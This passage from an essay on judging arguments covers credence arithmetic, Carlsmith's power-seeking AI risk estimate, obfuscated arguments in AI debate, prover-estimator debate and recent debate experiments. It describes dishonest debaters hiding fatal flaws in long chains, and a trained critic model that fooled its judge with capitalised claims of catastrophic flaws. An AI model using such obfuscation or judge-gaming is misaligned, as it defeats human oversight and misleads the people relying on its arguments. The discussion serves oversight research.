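The pass rule discards a lot of information. An objection with eight independent premises at 0.6 passes, although the probability that all eight are true is less than 2%. If the cut-off were 0.65 instead of 0.5, the pause objection would fail. ReviewScore used a version of this rule for its premise-based scores. The rule makes sense when each premise is plainly true or false, but it makes less sense for forecasts like P1.

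Averaging works badly when an argument needs all of its premises. The third objection in the table fails because one premise is certainly false, yet its average is 0.67, and an AI could raise that to 0.9 by adding seven obviously true premises. Averages are better suited to a list of separate considerations, where a weak one doesn't undermine the others. The weights can then reflect how central each consideration is, which expert raters in a later section score separately from strength.

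### What an objection has to defeat

All of this assumes that the argument needs every premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an abstract example of an argument that needs premise *p* but only one of *q* and *r*. Suppose *p* has an uncertainty of 1/11, and *q* and *r* have uncertainties of 2/11 each. Adding these gives a maximum uncertainty of 5/11 for the conclusion. But the argument can do without *q* or *r* as long as the other is true, and the chance that both are false is at most 2/11. Adams's refined version of the bound counts each of them at half weight, which reduces the maximum to 3/11.

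An objector therefore needs to know how the premises fit together. The premises of the pause objection are linked, so refuting P1 is enough to defeat it. Now suppose the AI adds the separate argument about secret projects, and that this argument has a 30% chance of being sound, independently of the first. The probability that at least one of the two is sound is:

1 − (1 − 0.336) × (1 − 0.3) ≈ 0.54

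If a defender of the pause completely refutes P1, the first argument no longer counts and the combined figure falls to 0.30. If the defender only lowers the credence in P1 from 0.8 to 0.4, the figure for the first argument falls to 0.168 and the combined figure to about 0.42. Both replies are good, but they only weaken the AI's case.

The calculation changes if the two arguments share an assumption. For example, both might assume that governments can't reliably detect large training runs. If governments can, they may be able to find secret projects and verify an agreement under which foreign developers pause too. A defender who shows that governments can detect these runs weakens both arguments at once, so treating the arguments as independent would overstate how well the AI's case can withstand a single reply.

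An objection can also weaken an argument even if it is probably wrong. The AI's conclusion, that a pause would raise the risk, contradicts a necessary premise of the position, that a pause would lower it. If the AI's conclusion has a probability of at least 0.336, that premise can have a probability of at most 0.664. Suppose a supporter of the pause had given the position's three premises probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. The product is 0.65. If the supporter lowers the second premise, the one the AI disputes, to 0.664, the product falls to 0.48. The supporter may still think the AI is probably wrong, but this argument no longer makes the case for a pause more likely than not.

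### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is the best-known attempt to apply this kind of arithmetic to a strategic argument about AI. The report concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from having power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as research or strategy. The worry is that such systems will seek power in ways nobody intended, because power is useful for almost any goal.

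Carlsmith breaks the argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070 and gives each a probability assuming the earlier ones are true. The last column of the table shows the running product of these probabilities.

| Premise | Probability given the earlier premises | All premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
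| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

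The result is about 5%. In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that the estimate had risen to more than 10%.

The probabilities can be multiplied because each one assumes the earlier premises are true. Adding up the uncertainties would be useless here, because they total 2.15 and no probability can be greater than 1. The product is a minimum for the probability of catastrophe, since AI systems could cause one even if a premise were false. Carlsmith mentions developers who build dangerous systems out of curiosity, without strong incentives, and would add perhaps one or two percentage points for such cases.

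The product is very sensitive to its inputs. Adding ten points to each of the first five premises and five to the last raises it to nearly 13%, and subtracting ten points from all six lowers it to under 2%. Carlsmith's own low and high estimates for the premises give results from about 1% to about 40%, and the report warns readers to hold the numbers lightly. (Theorists of AI debate have a condition, covered in the next section, that excludes arguments whose verdict depends on such small differences.)

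Still, the breakdown makes it easier to see where people disagree. A reader who is now sure of the first premise can replace 65% with 100%, which raises the product to about 8%. But they should also reconsider the other five figures. If the systems arrive much sooner than 2070, for instance, there will be less time to learn how to control them, so the third premise may be more than 40% likely.

### The multiple stage fallacy

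Some critics think that breaking a prediction into stages in this way makes the final probability too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this the *multiple-stage fallacy*. In the main example, from August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination, and gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. After Trump had passed four stages, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him 74%.

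Yudkowsky describes three mistakes behind such estimates. People multiply probabilities that aren't properly conditional on the earlier stages. They forget that other routes may lead to the same outcome. They also dislike extreme probabilities and give each stage a middling one, so anyone who wants a low answer can keep adding stages.

The first mistake is easy to make even for someone who knows about it. Suppose there was a 10% chance that Trump was an unusually strong candidate, with a 95% chance of passing each stage, and a 90% chance that he was a weak one, with a 45% chance at each. Before the race, his chance of passing any one stage is 50%. But his chance of passing all six is about 8%, roughly five times the 1.6% that comes from multiplying six 50% chances together. After four successes, he is probably a strong candidate, and his chance of passing the last two is about 68%, close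 to the market's figure. A forecaster who estimates his chance at stage five without first concluding that he is probably a strong candidate will put the number much too low.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares applies this criticism to the six premises. People who try to look reasonably uncertain about each step will give each about 50%, which multiplies out to about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% is between these, so Soares worries that it mostly reflects the method. Soares's own quick estimates show a smaller effect of the same kind, falling from 77% for a version of the argument with three premises to 69% for the version with six.

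Carlsmith had anticipated part of this and included the shorter version in the report, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which also multiply to about 5%. But the agreement is weak evidence against bias, because Carlsmith was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises and had tried to make the two sets of numbers consistent.

The report also restates the argument as a list of ways to avoid catastrophe. Soares thinks this doesn't help, because humanity escapes if any one premise is false, so assigning middling probabilities raises the estimated chance of survival. He suggests an argument in which *survival* needs several things to go right: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research culture. Someone who gave these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would get a 22.5% chance of survival.

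This is consistent with the 5% estimate because both products are minimums. The first allows any probability of catastrophe from 5% upward, and the second allows any probability up to 77.5%. In the inline replies to Soares's comments, Carlsmith objects that humanity might survive without all three conditions. If it had a 40% chance in those cases, its overall chance of survival would be 22.5% + 77.5% × 0.4, or about 54%. Together, the two arguments leave a wide range of probabilities open, which could be narrowed by estimating how likely catastrophe is when a listed condition fails.

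Carlsmith's main reply is that some predictions do need many things to happen. If someone predicts that a person will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them, multiplying small probabilities is the right response. The premises should match the argument's real uncertainties, so if one underlying fact, such as Trump's strength as a campaigner, drives several stages, it should be its own premise. Soares accepts that some predictions are like the lottery one, but still thinks that Carlsmith's breakdown makes the estimate far too low.

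Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, defends the method more broadly. Yudkowsky had called Kaufman's estimate for cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, an especially bad case of the fallacy. Kaufman replies that the probabilities were already conditional, that there is only one plausible route to revival, and that the estimate didn't come from a wish for cryonics to fail. But Kaufman concedes that it is hard to imagine the earlier steps succeeding and take full account of what that would show. An early version of the estimate also had so many categories of "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure.

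Kaufman cites businesses as evidence that the method works, because they routinely estimate what share of people will get through each step toward a purchase and multiply the results. Businesses are a favorable case, since they can count how many people who reached one step went on to the next. Nobody has such records for the fifth premise of Carlsmith's argument. The evidence against the method, Trump's nomination, is a single event, and events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. Kaufman is right that we would need many more examples to find out whether the method helps or hurts on average.

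A checker can test a set of credences by merging stages. For the pause objection, the checker would ask directly how likely it is that less careful foreign developers will overtake, without first separating P1 from P2. If the answer is 0.7 but the separate credences multiply to 0.56, the checker either thinks the two premises tend to be true together or has given at least one of them too low a credence. Working out which is usually more informative than averaging the two answers.

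## Errors that checking step by step can miss

All the rules for combining credences start from a verdict on each premise. But a checker can go through a bad argument step by step, find every step plausible, and miss the flaw. It may lie in how the steps fit together, or in a single step that nobody can find because the argument is so long.

### An experiment with film reviews

The research organization Ought ran an early test of this in 2020 and described it in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. The arguments were about reviews by the film critic Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it, such as "the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations". The expert had to be at least 90% sure the claim was true, or equally sure it was false. The expert then built a small tree of evidence, with subclaims supporting the main claim and quotes from the review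 supporting each subclaim. A second expert added quotes that counted against each step.

Each judge saw one step without the others. Some saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with the quotes for and against it. At least four people judged each step. Ought then applied a weakest-link rule, under which a claim counted as true only if every step in its tree passed.

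The analysis covered 49 trees with 207 steps. Of the main claims, 24 were true and 25 were false. People who saw the main claims without the evidence did no better than chance. Their median credence was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they were right about only 20 of the original 51 claims. So any success with the full trees had to come from the evidence.

With the full trees, the method accepted 11 claims, and 10 of them were true, a precision of 0.91. But it accepted only 10 of the 24 true claims, a recall of 0.42. Ought chose the settings for this result after seeing the data. The settings are which judgment to use for each step, from the lowest to the highest, and how high it must be for the step to pass. The first row of the table gives the settings used for the main result.

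| Judgment used for each step | Passing mark | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile (almost the lowest) | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 1st percentile | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th percentile | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th percentile (the median) | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The accuracy in the last row is barely above the 0.51 that rejecting every claim would give. The method did best when one very doubtful judge was enough to reject a step. This makes some sense, because the judges disagreed widely about the same steps and mostly leaned toward believing them, even when the claims were false.

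Choosing the settings afterwards can inflate precision. When Ought did this for the people who had seen no evidence, their precision was 1.0, because the best settings accepted only two claims and both were true. The experiment also doesn't show that splitting claims into subclaims helped. Trees with quotes but no subclaims reached a precision of 0.82 and an accuracy of 0.65, too close to the full trees' scores to show a difference with so few claims. The claims were also easy in one respect, since Ought's own staff wrote them and picked ones that suited small trees.

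### What the judges could not see

Ought examined nine false claims that passed and twelve true ones that failed under an intermediate setting. For eight of the nine false claims, judges did not notice that a key piece of evidence was missing.

One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's *political statement* had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasized the film's politics, emphasized its criticism of Chinese Communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. The reviewer was excited about the spread of the film's artistic treatment of history. None of the subclaims connects that excitement to the politics, although together they seem to support the claim. The second expert couldn't point out the missing connection because the rules allowed only quotes as rebuttals,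 and there was no quote that could show it was missing.

Steps that were still too complicated also contributed to eight of the nine errors. Even after the argument was split, judges still had to answer subtle questions about wording and about how the quotes for and against a claim fit together. Smaller steps might help, but each judge would then see less of the context.

Sometimes quotes were misleading only because they were taken out of context. One false claim was that a film is about high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". Anyone who read the full review would have realized that they were immature adults. One of them has a college degree, for example. But the evidence was scattered over perhaps 5,000 characters, and a rebuttal had room for 200.

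Spread-out evidence also caused true claims to fail. One review describes a woman named Ruth who puts up with an old racist, a truck belching smoke and a stranger who spoils the plot of her book, until she finally snaps. No single sentence reveals much about the film's quality, but the paragraph as a whole is clearly favorable. Judges who see only a few short quotes from it have little reason to think the reviewer liked the film. Ambiguous or indirect evidence of this kind contributed to six of the twelve cases in which a true claim failed.

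Ought used short texts, such as one-page reviews, so that an expert could know the right answer. Texts that short don't need to be split up, but the method is meant for arguments too long for one reader.

Even an argument as short as the pause objection can fail in this way, because the reconstruction doesn't say how long a lead must last to count as "overtaking". Suppose three people each check one premise. The person checking P1 imagines foreign developers taking the lead for a few months and finds that likely. The person checking P3 imagines careless developers staying ahead for years and agrees that this would make catastrophe more likely overall. Both are right about what they imagined, but a lead of a few months might add less danger than the safety research removes. In that case, the conclusion is unsupported even though all three premises were approved.

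One remedy is to have somebody read the whole argument again after checking the parts. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system of many AI agents for mathematics research that includes this step. A reviewer reads the original problem and the finished proof as a single argument, looking for definitions that change along the way, omitted cases, results used under the wrong assumptions, and a conclusion that doesn't match the question. If two sections don't fit together, the reviewer has to name both. For the pause objection, the reviewer would report that P1 and P3 need to use "overtake" in the same sense, which a person checking either premise alone couldn't see.

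### Obfuscated arguments

Rereading the whole argument works only if it is short enough to read. The main proposal for longer arguments is AI debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced in 2018. Two AI systems argue about an answer, and a human decides who wins. The human doesn't have to follow the whole argument, because the debaters focus on one disputed subclaim, then on a disputed part of that subclaim, and so on until they reach something simple enough for the human to judge.

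In 2020, researchers tried breaking arguments about physics problems into checkable parts, with people as debaters and judges. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong, but neither knew which few of the argument's many steps were false. The honest debater could say only that each step had a small chance of being wrong.

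Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. Mathematicians have fast tests that show whether a number is prime, and these show that RSA-2048 is not, without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to argue that it *is* prime can pick some number X and make two claims:

- RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
- RSA-2048 has no prime factor larger than X, apart from possibly itself.

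At least one claim is false, but the honest debater can't tell which one without knowing something about the factors. If the debate moves to either claim, the dishonest debater can split that claim's range of numbers into smaller ranges, and then split those. Almost every range contains no factor, so almost every claim the judge could check is true.

Barnes and Christiano also show how to do this in logic. Let F be a false claim, and G an unrelated claim that is as likely to be true as false. The debater defends F with two steps:

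- G
- G → F

Exactly one of the two steps is false. If G is false, the first step is false and the second, "if G then F", is automatically true. If G is true, the second step is false because F is false. Each step is equally likely to be the false one. The debater can then defend each step in the same way with a new coin-flip claim. To defend G, for example, the debater picks H and asserts H → G and (H → G) → G. There are now four steps, and still exactly one is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 steps, and someone who checks one at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the false one. Each step's uncertainty is then only 1/1,024, but the uncertainties add up to 1, so the sum rule from the previous section guarantees nothing about F.

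The debater picks a relevant subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, then argues that the subclaim is true and that it supports the answer. After enough rounds, either the debater is defending something true or they have many substantial false claims that they are allowed to assume.

Correct arguments can also be long and have many necessary steps, so judges can't simply distrust every argument like that. An expert who knows an answer from experience may have to spell out dozens of steps before a beginner can follow. In one honest physics argument, the largest disagreement about any final step was between confidence levels of about 100% and 96%. Judges often needed to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater, and Barnes and Christiano think that is probably an unreasonable requirement.

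They conclude that we can trust an argument only if it is small enough that checking steps at random would find a flaw, or robust enough that it stays correct unless many steps are false. They also think many important decisions can't be justified by arguments of either kind.

### When nobody can say which step is wrong

An AI could use such an argument in an objection without intending to deceive. Suppose someone doubts P3, and the AI defends it with forty steps about how competition affects safety. Each step seems 99% likely. If the steps are independent, the chance that they are all true is only about 67%. If the AI generated many chains of steps and kept the one that looked most convincing, any remaining errors are likely to be hard to see. A defender of the pause may have good evidence that P3 is false and still be unable to fault any of the forty steps.

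The roles can also be reversed. Suppose a company argues at length that its new model is safe, and an AI objects that the same reasoning would have approved an earlier model that turned out to be dangerous. If the objection is correct, something in the argument must be wrong, even if the AI can't say what. A reviewer would be mistaken to reject the objection because it doesn't identify a false premise.

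Zeno argued that a fast runner can never overtake a slower one with a head start, because whenever the fast runner reaches a point where the slower one was, the slower one has moved on. People knew that the conclusion was false long before anyone could explain convincingly which step fails. So it is reasonable to ask someone who rejects a conclusion which premise or inference they would give up, but they may be right even if they can't answer.

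A debater who claims that an argument contains an error, but can't locate it, needs some other reason to think the argument fails. In the RSA-2048 example, the honest debater has the primality test. A reviewer can examine that reason separately, and it may be much shorter than the disputed argument. But a dishonest debater can also claim that the proof of the primality test must contain an error somewhere. The judge then has to decide whether the debaters would have found an error if there were one. They probably would have in a short proof of a familiar kind, but their failure to find one in a search through an astronomical number of possible factors is almost no evidence that the search was correct.

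*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a way to test this. When one debater breaks a problem into subproblems, the other may set related subproblems in which it has secretly planted solutions. If the first debater can't solve those, there is less reason to trust its answers to the originals. The method works for only some kinds of problem. A checker could adapt it by secretly making one of the AI's forty steps false and asking the AI to find the altered step. If the AI can't, its failure to find a mistake in the original steps is weak evidence that there isn't one.

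### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that nobody has to find the flaw. One AI, the *prover*, defends an answer. The other, the *estimator*, only gives probabilities. In a slightly simplified form, the debate goes like this:

1. The prover states a claim, and the estimator gives a probability that it is true.
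2. The prover declares that this probability is too low, too high or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. The rules compare these with the estimator's earlier probability for the whole claim. If the two don't match, the prover gains points for having predicted the direction of the mismatch and loses points for having predicted the opposite.
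5. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim as the current claim.
6. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim. The prover gains if the estimator's probability was wrong in the direction the prover declared, and loses if it was wrong in the other direction.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains, and the stakes rise each round. The prover chooses which subclaim to attack. In the older form of debate, the opponent made that choice, so it had to know where the flaw was.

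Suppose a dishonest prover defends a false claim with ten necessary subclaims. Exactly one subclaim is false, and neither AI can identify it. The estimator can answer that the main claim is false, exactly one subclaim is false, and each subclaim is therefore 90% likely to be true. These probabilities are consistent, so the prover gains nothing from the comparison in step 4.

The prover must now pick a subclaim and declare that 90% is too low or too high. If it declares "too low" and a human judges the subclaim right away, the prover gains 0.1 the nine times out of ten that the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 the one time it is false. The average is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Declaring "too high" also averages zero. The prover can't expect to gain either way because the estimator's probabilities were as accurate as any the prover could give, even though the estimator never found the flaw.

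### What the theorems guarantee

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results. Both involve the number of rounds, *d*, and ρ (rho), which measures how sensitive the argument is to errors in its subclaims.

The first result, *completeness*, is that honest provers can win. If the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is stable enough for the chosen ρ, it can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does.

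The second is *soundness*, which means that dishonest provers can't do as well as honest ones. For any prover, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average payoff to the share of questions it answers correctly times 1/ρ^(d+1), plus a small margin. A prover that answers 60% of the questions correctly can therefore expect little more than 60% of what an honest prover is sure to get. This holds even if the argument is unstable and nobody can solve the subclaims.

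Soundness has two important limits. First, the estimator needs more computing power than the prover, by a factor that includes 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims at each step. That is 512 with three subclaims and about a billion with ten, so each step can have only a few subclaims. Second, the proof shows only that a good estimator exists. Nobody could run the procedure it uses to construct one, because that procedure requires the true answers, so AI developers would have to hope that training finds something similar.

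The prover and estimator also need roughly the same knowledge. In the discussion under *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Irving explains that a much stronger prover could find arguments that the estimator can't defend against. So a small, cheap model may be a poor estimator for objections from a leading one.

Finally, the guarantee covers average payoffs over many questions. It gives AI systems an incentive to learn to answer correctly during training, but it doesn't mean that a human who watches one debate about a pause will learn who is right.

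### Stability

An argument is *ρ-stable* if small errors about its subclaims can cause only limited errors about its conclusion. More exactly, suppose someone's probabilities give each subclaim at most a chance ε of having the wrong truth value. The chance of getting the conclusion wrong must then be at most ρ × ε, for every ε and however the errors overlap. This must hold at each step where the prover breaks a claim into subclaims.

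Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an argument that relies on a majority of scientific studies. Suppose 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works. At least 50 of the 200 would have to be wrong to erase the majority. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the expected number of wrong studies is 2, so the chance that 50 or more are wrong can't exceed 2/50, or 4%. This argument is stable with ρ = 4, and would remain so with 3,000 studies in the same proportions.

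When all the premises in a linked chain are true and the conclusion needs every one, the sum rule gives ρ equal to the number of premises. The pause objection has a ρ of only 3, which is acceptable. But in a chain of 300 steps, a 1% doubt about each step is compatible with the conclusion being certainly false.

Training on debates with *d* rounds needs on the order of ρ^*d* debates before it provides a useful signal, so it needs many more when ρ is high. With three rounds and ten subclaims in each, that is about 64 debates if ρ is 4. If every subclaim is necessary, ρ is 10 and training needs about 1,000 debates, the same as for picking one of the 1,000 final claims at random.

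If the argument is less stable than the chosen ρ allows, even an honest prover can lose. Suppose that all ten subclaims in the earlier example are true. A dishonest estimator can give the same answer as before, that the main claim is false and each subclaim is 90% likely. It is completely wrong about the main claim, but its error on any one subclaim is only 10 percentage points. If the prover splits that subclaim into another ten, the estimator can reduce the error to 1 percentage point. With the stakes set for ρ = 4 and two rounds of splitting, an honest estimator would lose 1/64, or about 0.016, to the prover, while the dishonest one loses 0.01. The estimator loses less by lying, so a correct argument earns the prover less than it should.

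The protocol can't make an exception for correct chains, because it can't distinguish them from chains with a hidden flaw. It rejects both, which is safer than accepting both. This may be sensible even outside debate. Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI, for example, is very sensitive to its six inputs, so any verdict that depends on whether the risk is above, say, 5% depends on differences in those inputs that nobody can judge reliably.

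Still, this excludes a lot. In the same discussion, Barnes notes that the protocol doesn't solve the original physics examples, where the honest arguments were long chains. Barnes also thinks the honest debaters may have been using the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. For mathematical proofs, which fail if a single step does, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a proof checker such as Lean for the mathematical subclaims and debate only for the rest. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proposes another protocol, designed to be "instance-optimal", which usually means about as efficient on each problem as any method could be.

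The definition of stability has also changed. In the July 2026 version of the paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that an earlier version had an error in its main theorem. The old definition used each subclaim's *conditional* probability (how likely it is given the others), while the new one uses its *marginal* probability (how likely it is on its own). Three later co-authors found and fixed the error.

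Evidence for P1 illustrates the difference. Suppose the AI cites five reports that foreign developers are catching up, and P1 holds if at least three are right. If each report is 90% likely to be right regardless of whether the others are right, the probability that at least three are right is about 99%. But if we know only that each report, taken on its own, is 90% likely to be right, the errors may cluster, for instance because several reports rely on the same leaked document. In the worst case, the probability that at least three are right falls to about 83%. The corrected definition requires an argument to withstand such clusters.

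Many pieces of independent evidence can make an argument stable, as Brown-Cohen and Irving proved for their original version. But people then have to judge whether the evidence is independent, and five reports that share a source can look like five separate reasons.

### The human judgment at the end

The theorems treat human judgment as an *oracle*, a source that answers any question in a single step. By definition, the right answer to the whole question is whatever follows from the human answers to the smallest questions it is broken into. If people are systematically wrong about those smallest questions, the protocol trains the AI systems to be wrong in the same way.

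In the pause debate, the last question might be whether waiting before a release shows more care than letting outsiders test the model. If human judges tend to think well of what their own country's labs do, a prover can learn to steer the debate toward such questions. An estimator can avoid losing points by predicting this bias, but that doesn't make the final answer correct. Irving accepts that systematic bias is a serious problem and gives an example from AI safety itself, where people love to be optimistic about new schemes.

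A human must also be able to answer the final question. That is a reasonable assumption for "does this function return the wrong value?", but it is much less clear that it holds for a question about values, which two careful people may answer differently. Debate can reduce the number of such judgments, but someone still has to make the ones that remain.

### Tests with language models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) ran the first complete test of prover-estimator debate. They trained small Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to debate answers to questions about long texts, with larger models in place of the human judge. The method didn't work in this test. The estimator's probabilities did not steadily improve, and with the smallest model its accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was usually negative or close to zero. In a sample debate with the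 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator's answers were all near 50%.

Guan and Hou argue that the main problem is structural, because incentives that are good in theory don't guarantee that a model will learn to follow them. Their experiment is weak evidence for this, though they may be right. The smallest prover barely changed during training, so it could not have learned which strategies work. The models were also tiny by 2026 standards and could hardly break a claim into sensible parts. Guan and Hou acknowledge that they kept the debates shallow and did not test hidden flaws, so the protocol's main intended benefit remains untested.

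Simpler forms of debate have done better. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model proposed solutions to problems in code, logic and mathematics, a critic said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged the solutions. Compared with having only the proposer explain its answer, adding the critic helped in five of eight combinations of models and subjects, mostly by getting judges to reject wrong solutions. Further rounds of rebuttal added almost nothing.

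However, the judges seem to have relied on the critic's verdict more than on its reasons. In one pairing of Qwen models, the judge's recall, roughly the share of cases it got right, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. A judge like this would offer little protection against an objection with a well-hidden error.

Training a critic to win can make its objections worse. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton trained one model to solve mathematics problems and another to attack the solutions, with a language model as the judge. Debate improved the solutions, closing about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on the correct answers. The critic pointed out some specific mistakes, but it also wrote in bold and capital letters that the solution contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw.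 The researchers had to limit the length of its visible output, because in early runs without a limit it fooled the judge so often that the accuracy of the solutions collapsed.

This is acceptable if people want only the solutions, since developers can discard the critic's text after training, but it is a problem if people want to use the objections. A correct objector would also say "There is a fatal flaw somewhere" about an obfuscated argument. The difference is whether the objector can give an independent reason to think the conclusion is false.

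None of these experiments tested debates that repeatedly split a claim into subclaims on questions without a known answer. Arcadia Alignment, a group that compares debate protocols, found that choosing the solutions a judge rated highest could reduce accuracy on coding problems, and that adding a critic prevented this. Its listed next steps include protocols that split problems into simpler subclaims and questions that are harder to verify.

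## Premises and framing that no test settles

Suppose the pause objection has passed every check so far. It is valid, good sources support its factual parts, and someone has reread the whole argument without finding a shift in meaning. A supporter of the pause can still reject the conclusion, and logic alone can't show that this is a mistake.

### Accepting the conclusion or rejecting a premise

The best-known example is the philosopher G. E. Moore's reply to skeptics, who doubt that we know anything about the world around us. One skeptical argument goes like this:

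- If you can't rule out that you are dreaming, you don't know that you have hands.
- You can't rule out that you are dreaming.
- So you don't know that you have hands.

Moore replied to skeptical arguments, roughly, that he did know the things the skeptic said he didn't, so at least one of the skeptic's premises had to be false. He thought it more certain that he knew he was holding a pencil than that the skeptic's philosophical assumptions were true.

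Moore's reasoning is valid too. A solver would show that the skeptic's two premises and the claim "you know that you have hands" can't all be true. Both sides can accept that result, because the skeptic rejects the claim about hands and Moore rejects a premise. The result doesn't show which of them is right.

Assigning credences doesn't settle which claim to doubt. If several claims can't all be true, their uncertainties must add up to at least 1, because at least one claim is false in every possible case. Someone who is 90% sure of each of the skeptic's two premises and 99% sure of knowing that they have hands has uncertainties of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.01, which add up to only 0.21. This person has to become less sure of at least one claim, but the arithmetic doesn't determine which.

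The same thing can happen to a supporter of the pause. Suppose she is 90% sure that a pause would not raise the overall risk, but then reads the AI's objection and finds the checker's credences in its premises reasonable. If the premises are independent, accepting those credences means she can be at most 66.4% sure that the risk would not rise. She could consistently either lower her 90% to that figure or keep it and lower her credence in P3 from 0.6 to about 0.18.

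Which one is reasonable depends on where the 90% came from. If she had studied how much safety research people completed during earlier slowdowns, she has evidence against P3. If she has only supported a pause for years, using her confidence against P3 would protect her view from any objection. Asking people for their credences in the premises before they see the conclusion can help prevent this. But seeing where a premise leads can also give good reason to doubt it. Gödel's axioms looked acceptable to many logicians until a program derived a contradiction from them.

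### Where the reasons run out

People usually defend a premise with another argument, which has premises of its own. For example, one premise of the position is that lowering the risk of catastrophe is worth the drawbacks of pausing. Suppose a critic objects that a two-year pause would delay new medicines and lead to a million deaths. The defender replies that the pause would lower the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 8%, and since the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, this saves 160 million lives on average.

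The critic can accept these invented numbers and ask why the average is what matters. Perhaps a million nearly certain deaths should count for more than a small change in the probability of a much larger number. The defender might answer that every life counts equally, however it is lost. The critic can ask why that supports using averages, and so on. (Carroll's Tortoise raised a different regress, about rules of inference. Here both people accept the logic and disagree about the premises.)

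Ancient skeptics knew that a chain of reasons can go on forever, return to an earlier claim, or stop at a claim with no further support. Factual chains often stop at an observation that both sides accept, such as a model's release date. Chains about values usually stop at a judgment that just seems right to someone. Breaking the argument into smaller claims helps people find that judgment, but they may still disagree about it.

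In *reflective equilibrium*, a method that John Rawls named and made famous, people start with their judgments about particular cases and their general principles. Where these conflict, they revise whichever seems less credible, and they continue until everything fits together. They don't look for a foundation that needs no support. As Carlsmith describes the process, intuitions about cases carry real weight but can be overruled, and a principle's simplicity and intrinsic appeal count somewhat in its favor.

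For example, someone might believe that a country should never do anything that raises the risk of catastrophe. But she also thinks it is right to keep a vaccine laboratory open, even though an accident there has a tiny chance of starting a terrible pandemic. She is surer about the laboratory, so she weakens the principle to allow small risks for large benefits. She had thought that the AI's objection to a pause, if correct, would be decisive. Under the weaker principle it isn't, because a pause might raise the risk slightly and have other large benefits. So her judgment about the laboratory, by changing her principle, has led her to give up her judgment about the objection.

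Beliefs can fit together perfectly and still be wrong. A person prejudiced against foreigners could end up with a consistent set of beliefs in which foreign developers' accidents show carelessness and domestic developers' accidents show bad luck. Peter Singer and other critics argue that many moral intuitions are leftovers of evolution, religion or custom, so a theory's agreement with them is poor evidence that it is true. Defenders of the method reply that people should discard judgments they made in haste, fear or self-interest, and consider rival theories and psychological research on where intuitions come from. Doing so would probably expose some prejudices.

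Different people may also reach different equilibria, as Carlsmith acknowledges. The defender and the critic who disagree about medicines could each have a consistent view. And since the method doesn't specify how much weight an intuition deserves, a determined person can keep almost any belief by revising everything else.

Some philosophers prefer to trust self-evident principles and give intuitions about cases little or no weight. They still have to judge which principles are self-evident, and people disagree about that too. With reflective equilibrium, a checker can at least write down the judgments a person refuses to give up and test whether they conflict. If they do, the person has to change at least one of them, but the checker can't determine which.

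### Premises that stand or fall together

So far we have assumed that a checker can test each premise separately. *Holists*, following the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine, point out that a test always involves several claims at once.

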